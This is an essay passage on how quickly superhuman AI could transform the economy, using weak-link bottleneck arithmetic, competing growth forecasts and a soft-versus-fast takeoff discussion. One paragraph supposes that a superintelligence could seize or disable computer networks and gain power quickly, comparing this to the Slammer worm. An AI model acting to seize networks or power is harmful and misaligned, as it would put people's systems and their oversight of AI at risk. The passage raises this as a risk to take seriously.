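Economists apply the bottleneck argument to the economy as a whole. They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links", because a chain can carry no more than its weakest link allows. (The term has nothing to do with the four numbered links in Vinge's argument.)

A simple calculation gives the upper limit. Suppose that machines take over some tasks and do them for free, that the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, and that no task can replace another. If the automated tasks used to account for a share s of all costs, total output can rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s):

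| Share of costs automated | Maximum rise in output | Extra growth per year over 10 years | Extra growth per year over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05-fold | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 30 percent | 1.4-fold | 3.6 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 2-fold | 7 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 90 percent | 10-fold | 26 percent | 8 percent |
| 99 percent | 100-fold | 58 percent | 17 percent |

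For comparison, Codreanu and colleagues note that American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived during that period without changing the long-run rate much. The table shows how a technology could revolutionize some jobs and still have a modest effect on growth. It also shows that the effect becomes enormous as the last tasks are automated, and that slow adoption greatly reduces the yearly rate.

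Economists' forecasts differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much machines will do. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by a total of about 0.7 percent over ten years. He assumed that companies would use it profitably for tasks that make up just under 5 percent of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent. His arithmetic is sound, but AI can now do far more than he assumed.

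Erdil and Besiroglu considered machines that could replace people in nearly all kinds of work. They found it plausible that such machines would speed up economic growth about tenfold, to around 30 percent a year, but thought high confidence in this was unwarranted. At that rate, the economy would double about every two and a half years and be almost fourteen times as large after ten years.

These forecasts are compatible. Acemoglu's applies when machines do only a few tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu's when they do nearly everything. To get from the first case to the second, machines would have to take over physical work, such as building, nursing, cooking and repairs, which makes up much of the economy. Machines are still much worse at controlling a body than at mathematics, so physical work is likely to be the bottleneck for some time. A superintelligence might design far better robots, but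 factories would then have to build hundreds of millions of them. A stock of one million robots that doubled every year would take about ten years to reach a billion.

### Days, years or decades

Vinge's fastest scenario, in which the world changes beyond recognition within about a hundred hours, is very hard to defend where the change depends on factories, farms or human bodies. Even Amodei, who expects a great deal from AI, rejects it. Kelly's argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the machines are, because a drug designer's intelligence doesn't affect how fast a patient's lungs scar.

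The exception is change inside computers. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of those that were vulnerable, within about ten minutes. Vinge reasonably cited the spread of malicious software as one reason to take a sudden transition seriously. A superintelligence would not need clinical trials or new factories to seize or disable computer networks, so it might cause a disaster or gain a great deal of power long before it could cure a disease.

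A transformation within years is plausible in fields where people can check results quickly, and it has already begun in mathematics and software. It might extend to biology if Amodei is right about how many discoveries a clever enough researcher could make. Transforming the whole economy seems more likely to take one to three decades after superhuman machines arrive. That would leave time to run trials, build robots and power stations, and change laws, and it would still be far quicker than the Industrial Revolution.

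Such a change would be a soft takeoff, and it would satisfy Vinge's definition of the Singularity. Kelly came close to accepting this version. He predicted that people would wait for instant miracles that never came, notice other benefits only slowly, and later look back and decide that the Singularity had already happened.
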